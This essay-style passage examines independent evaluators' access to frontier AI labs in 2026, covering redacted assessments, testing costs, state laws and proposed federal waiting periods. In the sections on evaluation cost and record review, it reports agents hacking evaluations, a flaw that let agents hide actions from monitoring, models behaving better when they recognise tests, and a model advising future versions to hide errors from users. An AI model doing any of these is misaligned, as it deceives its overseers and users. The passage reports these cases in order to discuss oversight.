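METR's most important published assessment came from a separate project at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but this covered only well-specified tasks, and they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

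METR's access to the scores of models that Anthropic had not released strengthened this finding. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

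Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. A second team with the same access could check METR's reasoning without anyone publishing the redacted details.

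METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, it said it was plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR judged the public version to have understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version alone, however good their AI.

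METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

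### Does AI make this scrutiny cheaper?

METR's assessment cost little in labour for what it revealed. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, about half a person-year, which would cost about $266,000 in pay even at the highest salary METR advertised. In the pilot at OpenAI, two researchers spent three weeks and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

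AI can do part of this work. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for the assessment, mostly to analyse data. In another case, METR needed to know how much human effort it takes to speed up the training of a small language model by 1 per cent. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates both gave about 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If AI estimates are usually that close, evaluators can skip many interviews.

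The companies can automate testing too. Anthropic used to rely on hundreds of outsiders, whom it paid for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it has now met its goal of an internal method that finds at least as much as all of them together. The safeguards may improve as a result. But the outsiders were independent of Anthropic, whereas the company decides what an internal system looks for and which findings to publish.

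Some costs of testing AI models are rising. When models could do only short tasks, evaluators could afford to hire people to do the same tasks for comparison. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and two experts, each paid $150 an hour, do every task. If each task takes 25 hours, the comparison costs $150,000. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, then a year later the test needs 200-hour tasks and the comparison costs $1.2 million. Running the models adds to the cost. In METR's study of training speed, which tested six models, each run could cost up to $10,000 in computing and operating expenses.

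Longer tests also produce longer records, which somebody has to check to make sure a successful agent didn't cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that appeared to complete long tasks but had hacked the evaluation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

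Evaluators also have to pay for security, because their access makes them worth attacking. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public models and ran up a large bill, and that in May others systematically probed its systems. METR does not believe they reached any sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing something artificial in about 13 per cent of automated test scenarios. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut one model's rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results, so some of the improvement could appear only in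 tests.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by reading records of what models did in ordinary use and during training, outside special tests. AI makes it affordable to read millions of these records, but only the company has them, so better models make outsiders more dependent on its cooperation. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them. They received more complete transcripts only on their third visit, and an investigation planned for two days took six, according to Reuters.

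The AI that reads the records may not be trustworthy either. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who used that model to review its own training records would risk having it hide errors from them too. A model from another company would be safer, but the evaluator may not be allowed to send it confidential data. An open-weight model running on a computer on the company's premises would avoid both problems, though its analysis would be somewhat weaker. Evaluators could also plant known examples of misconduct in the records and check whether the model reports them.

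### What the law adds

So far the companies have let evaluators in voluntarily, but three American states now require some openness by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

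The fines are tiny for these companies. A million dollars is about 1/80,000 of what Anthropic raised in November. The duty to report matters more than the fine. Hiding an incident would at most break a promise under voluntary terms, but hiding one past the legal deadline breaks the law, and a prosecutor or an angry shareholder can use that against the company.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess safety risks and warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act. It does not give the same protection to employees who warn a private evaluator or a newspaper. Legislators could close part of this gap by extending the protection to employees who warn evaluators.

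The annual audits will have to keep up with fast-changing models. If the models' ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits. An auditor could examine how the company makes decisions, such as who can overrule a safety team, because those rules change less often than the models do. Much will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Amodei proposed stronger federal rules in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The rules would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

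The wait would give evaluators time to do their work before the company builds on a new model. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so it would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Transluce's first assessment takes six weeks and would fit into either, while Apollo's takes four months, which is too long for both. Evaluators could save time by starting during training, as METR is doing at OpenAI.

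### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit it instead of the public. A rich company can host evaluators and write long risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. The leading companies would probably also help define which models count as dangerous. If every company has to wait, the leader may keep its lead. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which could be a sign that the danger is real or that the largest companies would all benefit.

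Amodei's defenders can reply that the plan targets frontier companies, so it need not burden small ones. New York already exempts developers below its revenue limit. The wait would also affect the leading company first, because that company has the much stronger model. Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public closed ones. If a 90-day wait delayed the next American model by its full length, and Chinese developers didn't wait, it could eliminate almost all of that lead. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for that, unless it expected the rule never to apply.

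The charge is stronger against the plan's power to block training than against its duty to publish incidents. The publishing duty gives the leading companies little they could use against a rival, but they could use the blocking power that way if their former employees advise the officials who hold it. A president could also use that power to punish a company, as Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon suggests. Congress could limit both dangers by requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting courts overturn their decisions quickly.

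### Can a company grant its own counterweight?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, the bank can't send them away, and their regulator can order it to stop a risky practice.

This dependence can lead evaluators to soften their reports so that they are invited back, even when nobody threatens them. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but disclosed that while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

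Evaluators still have some leverage. A company that expelled METR after promising it access would have to explain the decision to its staff, investors and the press. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so a company that refused next time would stand out. METR has also been willing to publicly contradict the company hosting it.

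Like a newspaper, METR can find out a good deal but can't make a company stop or pay. So its findings matter when an attorney general, a legislature or a large group of employees acts on them. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is further from being a counterweight, because Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

A law could give evaluators a sanction of their own by making companies depend on their reports. It could bar a company from using a much stronger model to build the next one until an evaluator the company did not choose had published a report on the stronger model. The company would then lose time whenever it withheld a transcript or argued over a redaction. Evaluators could abuse this power by stalling, so the law would need to set a deadline and let a court extend it if the company had kept back evidence.
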